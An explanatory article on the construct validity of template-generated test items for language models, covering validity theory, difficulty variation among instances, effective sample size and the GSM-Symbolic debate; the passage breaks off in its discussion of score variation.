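# Construct validity and naturalness of template-generated test items

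## Template-generated test items and what it means for them to be valid

A template-generated test item is a question that a computer program writes by filling in the blanks in a prepared text. Researchers use such items to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models are trained on enormous amounts of text, which can easily include published tests. A model trained on a question and its answer may repeat the answer without solving the problem. Changing the names and numbers each time makes such repetition harder.

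A program that generates questions from templates will produce nonsensical questions as well as good ones unless its author has ruled out the nonsense. Even a sensible question may test something other than what the author intended. A score on generated questions therefore needs an argument that the questions test a particular skill before anyone can treat it as a measure of that skill.

### The parts of a template

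Take a word problem of the kind that children get for homework, with the blanks (the slots) in braces:

> {name} buys {boxes} boxes of pencils. Each box holds {size} pencils. {name} gives {gift} pencils to a friend. How many of the pencils does {name} have left?

The author must also give each slot a range of values, such as 50 first names, 2 to 9 boxes, a box size of 6, 8, 10 or 12, and a gift of 1 to 30 pencils. A constraint across the slots requires the gift to be smaller than boxes × size, since nobody can give away more pencils than they bought. A rule computes the answer as boxes × size − gift. The text, ranges, constraint and rule together make up the template.

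One draw produces the question "Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. Maya gives 9 pencils to a friend. How many of the pencils does Maya have left?" The rule gives 39, which is stored as the answer key for this question. In another draw, Tomás buys 7 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 30, which leaves 26. Each of these questions is an instance, and all the instances of one template form an item family. The scorer is the code that compares a model's response with the answer key. A crude scorer that takes the last number in the response would pass "Maya has 39 left" but fail "Maya has 39 left out of 48", although both are correct.

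The constraint leaves 879 combinations of numbers, which make 43,950 instances when combined with the 50 names. None of them is a natural problem, meaning one that people wrote or encountered for some purpose other than filling a template. Naturalness is the degree to which an instance looks like a natural problem.

### Programs that start from rules

"Generator" is the broader term, for any program that produces questions with their answers. Some generators build a formal object first and then put it into words or symbols, instead of starting from a sentence with gaps. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes a suite of such generators, which produce planning problems in randomly built worlds, first-order logic problems and exercises in parsing strings under a formal grammar. Each generator has a single numeric difficulty setting that changes things like plan length or proof depth.

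*ArgGYM* (2026), a test of reasoning in which further information can overturn a conclusion, follows the usual steps for generating items. Its program constructs a candidate set of rules and a task, checks that the candidate contains the kind of reasoning the task is about, and computes the correct result with a symbolic engine. It discards the candidate if either the check or the computation fails.

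Some generated problems can be scored without a stored answer. In the number game Countdown, the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses it as an example of procedural generation, where explicit rules sample the terms, constraints or values of each problem. Several expressions may reach the same target, so a sound scorer evaluates the solver's expression and checks that the result equals the target.

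Slot-filling templates and rule-based generators tend to fail in different ways. A slot template starts with a sentence that a person wrote, so the wording stays fairly ordinary, but the same structure is repeated thousands of times. A rule-based generator can vary the structure freely, but it may produce problems that nobody has had a reason to pose.

Evaluators like both for similar reasons. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released a library of more than 100 generators with scorers, and argued that such programs remove worries about memorisation, supply unlimited questions and let researchers set the difficulty. These claims are broadly right, though each is somewhat overstated. Fresh numbers prevent a model from recalling an exact question, but not from practising on the item family. A developer can train a model on the same generator that an evaluator later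 uses, and the library was built mainly for training.

A difficulty setting labelled "hard" need not mean the same thing from one task to the next. Stojanovski and colleagues found in May 2025 that the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI model of the time, dropped by 71.9% between the easy and hard settings on code tasks and by 25.6% on algorithmic ones. *ArgGYM* describes its fifteen settings as levels of structural richness and does not claim to have calibrated their difficulty. An unlimited supply of questions is also of little use if the program that generates them has a bug. This is a real possibility, since *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), a later paper on the same suite, reports mismatches among generation, wording, answers and scoring in several collections.

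### Construct validity

Suppose a model answers 95% of the pencil instances correctly. If the claim is only that the model can answer pencil instances, it is hard to dispute, because the template defines every question the claim covers and a random draw samples them fairly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described this as content validity, in which the tester defines a universe of items and samples systematically within it.

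People use tests to make claims about a construct, the skill or disposition behind the performance, such as multi-step arithmetic reasoning. No list of questions completely defines "reasoning", and no outside measurement can establish who has it. Cronbach and Meehl argued that an investigator in this position must ask what accounts for the differences in scores and gather evidence that supports one explanation over its rivals. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

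The definition applies validity to an interpretation of a test score, so the same score can support one interpretation but not another. Scores on the pencil template might be good evidence that a model can multiply and subtract small numbers but poor evidence that it reasons mathematically. The professional standards for American educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes, also tie validity to particular interpretations and proposed uses.

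*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two major threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. The pencil template always has one multiplication followed by one subtraction, and the answer uses every number in the text. A model could get every instance right and still fail on a problem with a fraction or a number it should ignore.

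The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, which is differences in score that come from something besides the construct. Heavy reading demands make a test of subject knowledge harder for poor readers, and a stray clue in the format lets test takers answer correctly without the skill. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick admitted that the line is contentious. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power.

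A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives about the same result when repeated, without being valid. Generated tests can be very reliable. If a model's true accuracy on the pencil family is 50%, its score on 1,000 random instances will fall within about three percentage points of that in 19 runs out of 20. The scores would repeat just as closely if the answer rule added the gift instead of subtracting it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks with a scoring method) can return the same score repeatedly while covering too little of its construct. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency, which a thousand near-copies of one problem would have, may lower validity.

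Face validity, which means that a test looks as if it measures the right thing, is an even weaker standard. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a column of mercury doesn't look like hotness, yet it turned out to be a better index of temperature than the sense of touch people first checked it against. Likewise, an odd-looking question may measure a skill well where an ordinary question about pencils measures it badly. Unnatural wording damages a test when it changes who succeeds, which can be established only with evidence.

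Theorists have not agreed on how to establish construct validity for language models. Messick, and later the measurement theorist Michael Kane, asked whether the evidence supports an interpretation of the scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) objects that this approach leaves constructs as abstract as reasoning too vague. It returns to the proposal in the 1955 article that researchers set out a network of laws connecting the construct to other constructs and to things they can observe. The objection has some force for generated tests, because "reasoning" is often not defined beyond the tasks the generator produces.

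### From a score to a skill

Kane's approach is the easier one to use because it requires an evaluator to write down each assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to machine learning. They write the argument as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measured performance, A the extra assumptions and I the intended conclusion. Following Kane, they compare the argument's steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can undermine the inference even if the others hold.

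For generated items, the step from "scores well on these items" to "has the skill" rests on six premises.

1. The answer key and the scorer are right. If the program adds the gift, it stores 57 for Maya's question and marks every correct response wrong.
2. Each question has a determinate answer. Without the constraint, someone could buy 2 boxes of 6 pencils and give away 30.
3. Solving the question needs the skill. If the range allowed a single box, the multiplication would vanish, and a model that can only subtract would get the answer.
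4. Solving it needs nothing else that could cause failure. With 7,943 pencils to a box, a model might choose the right steps and slip in the long multiplication.
5. The instances represent the problems that the claim is about. Pencils in boxes are a thin sample of "grade-school mathematics", and a uniform draw from 1 to 30 may not resemble the numbers in real schoolwork.
6. Instances of one template are interchangeable where they are meant to be. 5 × 10 − 10 is probably easier than 7 × 12 − 29. That is a defect if the author wanted equal questions, and no defect if the author varied the numbers to change the difficulty.

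Claims based on high scores depend on different premises from claims based on low scores. Someone who doubts a high score should first look for questions that a model can answer without the skill, then check how much of the skill the questions cover. For a low score, the things to look for are wrong answer keys, impossible questions and demands beyond the skill being tested. A critic of a generated test therefore doesn't need to challenge all six premises, and more evidence for an undisputed premise doesn't help defend a claim.

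The requirement that an item demand nothing beyond the skill being tested is probably the hardest to pin down, because most problems mix several abilities. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used set of human-written grade-school word problems. Its creators attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scorer then evaluates. "4 × 12 − 9" would count as a full answer to Maya's question, and a multiplication error could no longer be mistaken for a failure to understand the question. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites GSM-Symbolic to support the view that some benchmarks lack construct validity. Scores fell when GSM-Symbolic altered GSM8K-style questions, but extra demands in the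 altered questions could also cause such a fall.

Generators help with one part of the argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for concluding that a model would score about the same on more questions from the same source: the test questions are independent of the model, they are independent random draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. A generator can meet the last two almost by construction, and it meets the first as long as nobody has trained the model on its output. The evaluator can then safely conclude that the model would do about as well on more pencil instances. Extending that conclusion to other tests, and to the skill in general, requires evidence that the generator cannot supply.

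### The prediction that follows

If all six premises hold, scores on the generated items should agree with scores on natural problems that require the same skill. Cronbach and Meehl stated the general principle that two tests of the same construct should correlate.

Two tests can agree on systems' scores, on their ranking, or on one but not the other. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives stronger support to claims about which model is better than to claims about how often a model errs. Evaluators who use a generated test should also say which kind of agreement they expect. Concurrence is the degree to which two tests rank the same systems in the same order.

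If two tests that were predicted to agree do not, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, as Cronbach and Meehl pointed out. Agreement can mislead too, because stronger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so two tests may rank them alike while measuring different skills. The remedy is to also check that a test does not correlate too closely with tests of other constructs, which psychologists call discriminant validity. They call agreement between tests of the same construct convergent validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

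Training is another way to test the link. Cronbach and Meehl recall an old view that a test measures something real if coaching for it also improves pupils' schoolwork, but is a poor measure if coaching improves only their test scores. Stojanovski and colleagues in effect coached two small language models on generated mathematics problems, then tested them on problems from outside the library. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, but gained only half a point on GSM8K, less than the standard error of 1.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1 points on MATH and half a point on GSM8K. Going by the reported standard errors, only Qwen's gain on MATH clearly stands out from the noise, so the training carried over in that case and perhaps not in the other three.

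### How often benchmark builders make the case

The largest review of current benchmarking practice was published by Bean and colleagues in November 2025. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out all but 522, and human reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, including what it claimed to measure, how its authors chose and scored the tasks, and what they concluded.

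Of the articles, 53.4% presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. This includes every article that made a case, good or bad, so it doesn't mean that half the benchmarks are valid. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were of concepts whose meaning researchers dispute. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

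Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% did so in part. At least some random sampling from a defined space of tasks was used in 17.1%. These figures are uncertain because two reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed on the sampling method only 37.8% of the time, which corresponds to 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

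The concern behind the numbers is still sound, and Bean and colleagues illustrate it with the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable by hand, so success on them doesn't predict success with larger numbers. A generator could easily draw larger numbers, and the new questions would cover more of arithmetic but look less like the competition. Whether to use them depends on what the test is meant to measure. This choice comes up often, since 47.5% of the benchmarks in the review used synthetic examples to increase their size. Bean and colleagues advise builders to verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially when a program produced it.

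## Whether instances of one template are equally hard

In the pencil template, Maya's question ends with 48 − 9, which requires borrowing from the tens column, and Tomás's ends with 56 − 30, which does not. Treating the two as the same question assumes that borrowing doesn't affect who answers correctly. Educational testers met this problem long before language models. Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003), in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, trace it to a 1968 system of arithmetic tests by Hively, Patterson and Page, in which explicit rules described every question that could appear. Researchers of that period knew they had to control difficulty, but they couldn't predict it because they had no theory of how people solve such questions.

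The practice is now called automatic item generation, and testers call a template an item model. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, present it as a way to meet the demand for a large and continuous supply of questions. Testers divide the features that a template can vary into radicals, which the author varies to change the difficulty, and incidentals, which the author expects not to affect it. The buyer's name in the pencil template is presumably an incidental. Borrowing is probably a radical, whether or not the author thought of it.

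Isomorphs are instances with the same underlying structure but different surface content. Bejar and colleagues reserve the word for instances that are also equally hard. Equal difficulty has to be checked, because a shared structure doesn't guarantee it.

Testers have tried to make instances equally hard in two ways, which they call strong theory and weak theory. With strong theory, they use research on how people do the task to predict an instance's difficulty from its features. This works in narrow domains such as mentally rotating shapes. With weak theory, they follow good practice to turn a question whose difficulty is known from use into a template, and expect the new instances to be about as hard as the original. Researchers who turn existing benchmark questions into templates rely on weak theory, often without the human trials that testers would run.

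### One set of parameters for every instance

Bejar and colleagues worked on the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools. The test was adaptive, meaning a program picked each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. Picking well requires knowing in advance how hard each question is. Testers normally learn this by trying the question on many people, which they cannot do with a question generated during the exam.

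Their solution was to estimate one set of parameters for the template and assign it to every instance. They used a standard formula for the probability that a candidate of ability θ answers correctly:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones, and c is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses right. If all instances have the same a, b and c, it makes no difference which one a candidate gets.

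One of their templates shows how hard it is to make instances equally difficult. It gives a map scale, such as 1 centimetre to 30 kilometres, and asks which is greater, the map distance between two cities 2,000 kilometres apart or 60 centimetres. The scale can be 30, 60 or 90, the real distance can be 2,000 or 4,000, and the units can be metric or imperial, which makes 12 instances. The second quantity is always the map distance rounded down to a multiple of ten, so the first is always greater. The gap is about 11% for five of the six combinations of scale and distance. For the sixth, a scale of 30 and a distance of 4,000, the quantities are 133.3 and 130, a gap of under 3%. A candidate who estimates instead of calculating could easily get that one wrong and the others right.

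Bejar and colleagues first simulated how such variation would affect scores. They had turned 147 of a pool of 408 GRE questions into templates. The simulation drew each instance's "true" parameters at random around the template's values and used them to generate simulated candidates' answers. The scoring program used only the template's common parameters. It allowed for the variation by averaging the probability curves of many possible instances and fitting a single curve to the average. When instances differ in difficulty, the averaged curve is flatter than any individual curve, so each answer gives less information about the candidate.

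They tried three levels of variation, in which the standard deviation of difficulty within a template was about 0.15, 0.49 and 0.58. The difficulties of 20 of the original GRE questions had a standard deviation of 1.15. At the lowest level, scores were almost as precise as with identical instances. At the other two they were less precise, though a longer test could make up for the loss. None of the conditions produced bias, meaning scores that were too high or too low on average.

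The simulation found no bias, but it centred the instances' difficulties on the template's stored value, so easy and hard draws tended to cancel out. If a generator mostly produces questions harder than the one its author started from, everyone's score will fall, and a longer test won't correct this.

The researchers then gave an adaptive test to volunteers who had already taken the GRE. Between 14 and 21 of each person's 28 questions were generated. Among the 243 people with usable data, the new scores correlated at 0.87 with their earlier GRE scores, which is about the same as the correlation between two sittings of the real section. The average score fell from 718 to 693. Bejar and colleagues attributed this to regression to the mean, since the volunteers' earlier scores were unusually high, and perhaps to weaker motivation. Slightly harder instances would also lower the average, and the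 study's design cannot separate these explanations.

In a second test, the researchers compared instances directly. They wrote three forms from the same 20 templates, with a different instance of each template on each form, and randomly assigned 277 people to the forms. The difficulties of instances of the same template correlated at between 0.80 and 0.88 across forms. Under simple assumptions, this means that differences between templates account for 80% to 88% of the variation in difficulty, and differences between instances of the same template account for the rest. Some of the variation within templates is noise, because only about 92 people took each form.

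These results are good, but experienced test developers had first written out sample instances by hand and rejected any template whose instances seemed to vary much in difficulty. The figures provide little evidence about templates without this screening.

### What changed the difficulty for pupils and students

*Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* (Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study from Luxembourg's national school monitoring programme. The researchers wrote 48 templates for picture-based mathematics questions in Grades 1, 3 and 5 and generated 612 instances from them. In 2021 and 2022, 35,058 pupils took the main mathematics test, and random samples of them, about 22,400 pupils in all, also answered one of several booklets of generated questions.

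The templates varied features that the researchers expected to affect difficulty, such as the size of the numbers or the need to carry a digit. They also varied the context (the objects and scenes in the pictures), which was not supposed to affect it. For each template, the researchers first fitted a statistical model that gave every instance its own difficulty. They then fitted a simpler model in which instances with the same features shared a difficulty, and kept it if it did not fit significantly worse. An instance that did not fit its group kept its own difficulty.

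The features accounted for 288 of the 360 instances (80%) in numbers and operations and 135 of 252 (54%) in space and shape. Sonnleitner and colleagues report higher overall figures, 82.29% and 64.93%, because they average the templates' percentages, so a template with 48 instances counts as much as one with a handful. Both pairs of figures measure how many instances needed no separate difficulty, not how much variance the features explained. The standard for this, "not significantly worse", is lenient when the sample is small.

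Some templates failed completely, including a first-grade template about shapes whose 48 instances the researchers could not group at all. In space and shape, the worst template in each of the three grades tested the same skill, analysing geometric figures, so the cause may be the skill itself or the format these questions shared. In numbers and operations, the researchers were surprised to find that it mattered whether children had to compare objects arranged horizontally or vertically, and whether the answer to a calculation was odd or even.

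The supposedly incidental contexts often changed the difficulty too:

| Grade | Numbers and operations: templates affected by context | Space and shape: templates affected by context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| 5 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

In Grade 3, context affected 7 of the 8 templates in numbers and operations. The effect usually came from one particular picture, and the researchers found no rule for predicting which one. Context effects also depended on pupils' migration background in eight templates in each domain. Language background mattered much less, which suggests that unfamiliar content was more of an obstacle than unfamiliar words.

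A feature can also be a radical for one group and an incidental for another. Carrying and larger numbers made questions harder for younger children but had no significant effect by Grade 5, probably because the older pupils had practised so much. A template whose questions are equally hard for eleven-year-olds could therefore produce questions that vary in difficulty for six-year-olds. For the same reason, trials on people cannot establish that a template's instances are equally hard for a language model.

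University students seem to be less affected by which instance they get. Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, analysed two years of answers to questions from more than 300 generators in four science and engineering classes at the University of Illinois. In most cases, the choice of parameters had no significant effect on difficulty. The exceptions more often involved a parameter with fewer than ten possible values, because such a parameter sometimes switches between different versions of the problem. For example, changing a force's direction from down to up can change how the solution is set up, while changing its size from 13 to 14 newtons rarely does. When a parameter did affect difficulty, the researchers could generally see why after looking at the data.

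In practice, it makes sense to check the slots with few values first. But an effect that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially if few students saw each value.

*Predicting the difficulty of automatic item generators on exams* (Chen, West and Zilles, 2019) found that the success rate for a generator on an exam was on average within 5% of the rate on students' last practice attempt, although the students generally faced new instances. *Are We Fair?* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) examined computer science exams that draw each student's questions from random pools. These pools mix different questions, so their difficulty should vary more than that of instances of one template. In simulations, the worst effect of an unlucky draw was about 5 percentage points on an exam, and ordinary chance accounted for most of the variation in a student's score. A teacher may well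 accept an effect of that size, but it would be a serious problem for a benchmark on which two models differ by two points, if each model got its own draw.

### The same problem with a different story

The studies discussed so far mostly changed numbers and pictures but kept the form of the question. Psychologists have gone further, rewriting the whole story while keeping the problem's logical structure fixed. Their standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

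In one rewritten version, three monsters of different sizes pass globes to each other. A monster holding two globes may give away only the larger, and no monster may receive a globe while holding a larger one. In another version, the monsters keep their globes but change the globes' sizes. The monsters now correspond to the disks, and the possible sizes to the pegs. Every position and legal move in one version has a counterpart in the other, and their shortest solutions are the same length.

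People nevertheless find some versions much harder than others. In early work by Hayes and Simon, the size-changing version took about twice as long as the passing version. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider set of versions in a 1985 study and found difficulty ratios of up to 16 to 1, according to *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991). The original puzzle with physical disks and pegs was the easiest.

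Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference in difficulty to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. To check a move in the version where globes pass between monsters, the solver compares two existing globes, but in the version where globes change size, the solver must first imagine the new size and then compare it with another globe. The rules of the size-changing version are also harder to remember.

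That extra burden slows each move too little to explain the total difference, which comes mostly from planning. While the rules still take up most of their memory, people cannot plan even two moves ahead, so they wander without getting closer to the goal. They return to the rules after illegal moves, and the rules gradually become easier to hold in mind. Once people can plan two moves ahead, they finish quickly, at about the same speed in every version. A slight increase in memory load can therefore greatly lengthen the wandering phase. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people solved the size-changing version in half the time when they manipulated it directly on a computer instead of using paper and pencil, so the way a tester presents a problem can also matter.

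The 16-to-1 ratio is extreme and should not be taken as typical of generated questions. Replacing "pencils" with "marbles" keeps every object in its role, whereas the monster stories change what the solver has to imagine. The ratio also may not hold for language models, since the rules stay in the model's prompt throughout. But it does refute the general claim that questions with the same logical structure and solution length must be equally hard. A generator that rewrites stories around a formal problem relies on that claim unless someone has tested the stories separately.

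### Separating templates from instances

Statisticians describe this variation by splitting an instance's difficulty into parts. For instance i of template j:

b_ij = μ + u_j + v_ij

The average difficulty over all templates is μ. The term u_j is how far template j departs from that average, so μ + u_j is the mean difficulty of its item family. The last term, v_ij, is how far instance i departs from its family's mean. If v_ij is zero for every instance in a family, the family is isomorphic in the strict sense that Bejar and colleagues use.

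A mixed model estimates these parts from the answers. It treats the template departures u_j as random draws from a distribution, called a random effect per template, and estimates how widely they spread. It can do the same for the instances, and it can include fixed effects, such as the average extra difficulty of questions that require borrowing. A re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic scores uses a mixed model for this reason.

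According to Sonnleitner and colleagues, earlier projects that relied on weak theory often needed random effects for individual instances, because questions meant to be equally hard differed in difficulty. *A Framework for the Pre-Calibration of Automatically Generated Items* proposes a model with separate mean and variance parameters for judging how well the generation process worked. *Modeling The Variability of Automatically Generated Items* finds that including the effects of incidentals can improve estimates of ability, especially when difficulty varies widely within a family. In *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models*, Sinharay and Johnson (2005) offer several rough diagnostics and a rigorous statistical one for how close a family is to isomorphic. They add that scoring tests built from templates needs more research.

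The simplest check compares the spread of success rates within a family with the spread that chance alone would produce. Suppose a model answers each of 50 pencil instances 20 times, with some randomness, and gets half of all the answers right. If every instance were equally hard, the 50 success rates would still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Observing 11 points is therefore no sign of unequal difficulty, but observing 30 would be strong evidence of it.

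Repeated answers to each instance are essential. With only one answer per instance, a 50% score on the family could mean that the model has an even chance on every instance, or that it always solves the half without borrowing and never solves the other half. The first pattern suggests an unreliable method, and the second a specific gap in skill. An evaluator could also distinguish them by recording the suspected feature and comparing success rates with and without it, but only for features someone has thought of.

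### How much information 5,000 questions carry

Instances of one template do not provide independent evidence about a broad skill. A model that has solved 30 pencil questions will probably solve the next, and a model that misreads the phrase "have left" may fail all of them. The intra-family correlation, ρ, measures this dependence as the correlation between the right-or-wrong scores on two random instances of the same template, when the template is drawn at random from the wider set.

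Suppose a test has 100 templates with 50 instances each. The model solves every instance of 25 templates and no instance of another 25, and it has a 50% chance of solving each instance of the remaining 50 templates. Its average score is 50%, and ρ is 0.5 because differences between templates account for half of the total variance in its scores.

To see what this does to the precision of the average, take one family of m instances whose scores each have variance σ². If the instances were independent, their sum would have variance mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of questions by that factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

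effective sample size = 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 196

An analyst who ignored the templates would report a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 7 points. Two models could easily differ by 4 points on such a test because of which templates its author happened to write.

Generating more instances barely helps. With 100 templates and ρ at 0.5, the effective sample size can never exceed 200:

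| Instances per template | Total questions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 |

Spreading the 5,000 questions over 200 templates, with 25 instances each, would raise the effective sample size to about 385. The gain depends on ρ, which evaluators have to estimate from their own data. If ρ were 0.05, the original 5,000 questions would have an effective sample size of about 1,450.

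When a template's instances are closer to isomorphic, an evaluator can swap one for another more safely but learns less from each extra instance about performance on other templates. Extra instances are still useful for studying the family itself, for example to find out whether borrowing causes the errors.

The 7-point margin applies when the 100 templates stand in for a larger set of problems, such as school mathematics in general. If the claim covers only these 100 templates, the choice of templates adds no uncertainty, and the margin shrinks to about 1 point. The 7-point margin also assumes the templates are roughly a random sample from the larger set. Authors usually write the templates that occur to them, and the formula doesn't measure the error this introduces.

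Comparing two models on the same templates is often more precise than measuring either one alone, because a template that is hard for both does not affect the difference between them. The evaluator calculates the difference in accuracy on each of the 100 templates. If these differences average 3 points with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 10/√100, or 1 point, so the lead is probably real for templates of this kind. Treating the 5,000 answers from each model as independent would ignore both the pairing of the models and the grouping of items by template, so the standard error could be too large or too small.

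## The dispute over GSM-Symbolic and its changed numbers

Researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic from GSM8K to test whether language models reason through grade-school problems or match them to similar problems in their training data. It has 100 templates, with 50 instances of each. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, reported that most models did worse once the names and numbers had changed. They suggested that current models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

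Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Critics dispute both the size and the cause of the variant effect, which is the change in a model's accuracy from original questions to their template-generated variants. Much of the argument is about whether the new numbers were also harder to calculate with.

### From 100 questions to 5,000

The researchers picked 100 questions at random from GSM8K's test set of 1,319. They turned each into a template, with conditions such as divisibility so that the answers were whole numbers. They then arranged the generated questions into 50 sets of 100, with one question from each template in every set.

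GSM-Symbolic used automated checks to confirm that the original values met each template's conditions and led to the original answer. The researchers also read ten random instances per template and, after testing the models, looked again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models. Twenty-one were open models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small even by 2024 standards. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. Each prompt included eight worked examples from GSM8K before the question.

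Other versions of the test changed the problem itself. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes. With one added clause, the price falls again after 25 minutes. With a second, the caller gets a 25% discount if the bill exceeds $10. There was also an easier version with a clause removed, and a version called NoOp with an added clause that should make no difference to the answer. The results for five of the models, in per cent correct, give an idea of the range:

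| Model | Original 100 | Changed names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 averaged lower on the variants with changed names and numbers than on the originals. When the researchers changed only the names, scores stayed close to those on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores and made them vary more from set to set. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this variation, the decline, and the steeper decline when they added clauses as signs of pattern matching.

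The results for the strongest models already fit that conclusion poorly, at least outside the NoOp version. GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the numbers changed, and o1-preview did no worse with two added clauses than with none. The decline is large mainly in small models, so it can't support a claim about language models in general.

### Ranges that leave out the original numbers

The paper's example template comes from a question about a woman who gets out toys for her nephew. It gives the numbers of building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings and the total with a new tube of bouncy balls, then asks how many balls were in the tube. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in a blog post re-analysing the study, noticed that this template cannot produce the question it came from. They listed its ranges beside the original values in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations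 of language models* (2025), another version of the post:

| Quantity | Original value | Range in the template | Range the critics propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 | 4–40 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 | 1–20 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 | 1–20 |
| All toys | 62 | 100–500 | 10–100 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85–200 | 4–40 |

The smallest possible total is well above the original 62, and the smallest possible answer is six times the original 14. The check that the original values met a template's conditions evidently did not test whether they fell within its ranges. The new values are also less natural, since few people buy a tube of 150 bouncy balls for a nephew.

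Mirzadeh and colleagues say they deliberately kept their number ranges close to GSM8K's. They had to widen the ranges slightly to get enough valid combinations of values, because many combinations break a template's conditions. By their own counts, GSM-Symbolic has fewer one-digit and two-digit answers than GSM8K and more three-digit ones, but they consider the difference too small to matter for modern models.

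A model that had memorised the answer 14 would still be right if the names changed, but wrong if the numbers changed. A model that had memorised nothing but sometimes made mistakes on longer sums would show the same pattern if the new numbers made the sums longer. Changing the numbers therefore tests for memorisation only if the new numbers are about as easy to work with as the old ones.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much the wider ranges could lower accuracy. They gave two of the models plain additions, such as 147 + 562, and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the number of digits and carries. They used it to predict how often each model would get all three sums in the toy question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with their own ranges, a gap of 4.5 points. The model's accuracy actually fell by 5.9 points from originals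 to variants. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the predicted gap was only 0.8 points.

The close match for Phi-3.5-mini is suggestive, but it comes from one template out of 100, and the estimate treats subtraction as addition. The formula also predicts that the model would slip on more than 13% of toy questions even with smaller numbers. If other questions were similar, slips would account for all the mistakes the model made when it scored 88% on the original questions, which seems too many. The estimate therefore shows that harder sums could produce a drop of this size in a weak model, but finding out whether they did required looking at all the templates.

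### How much variation chance produces

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that scores varied so much between sets that differed only in names and numbers. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart.

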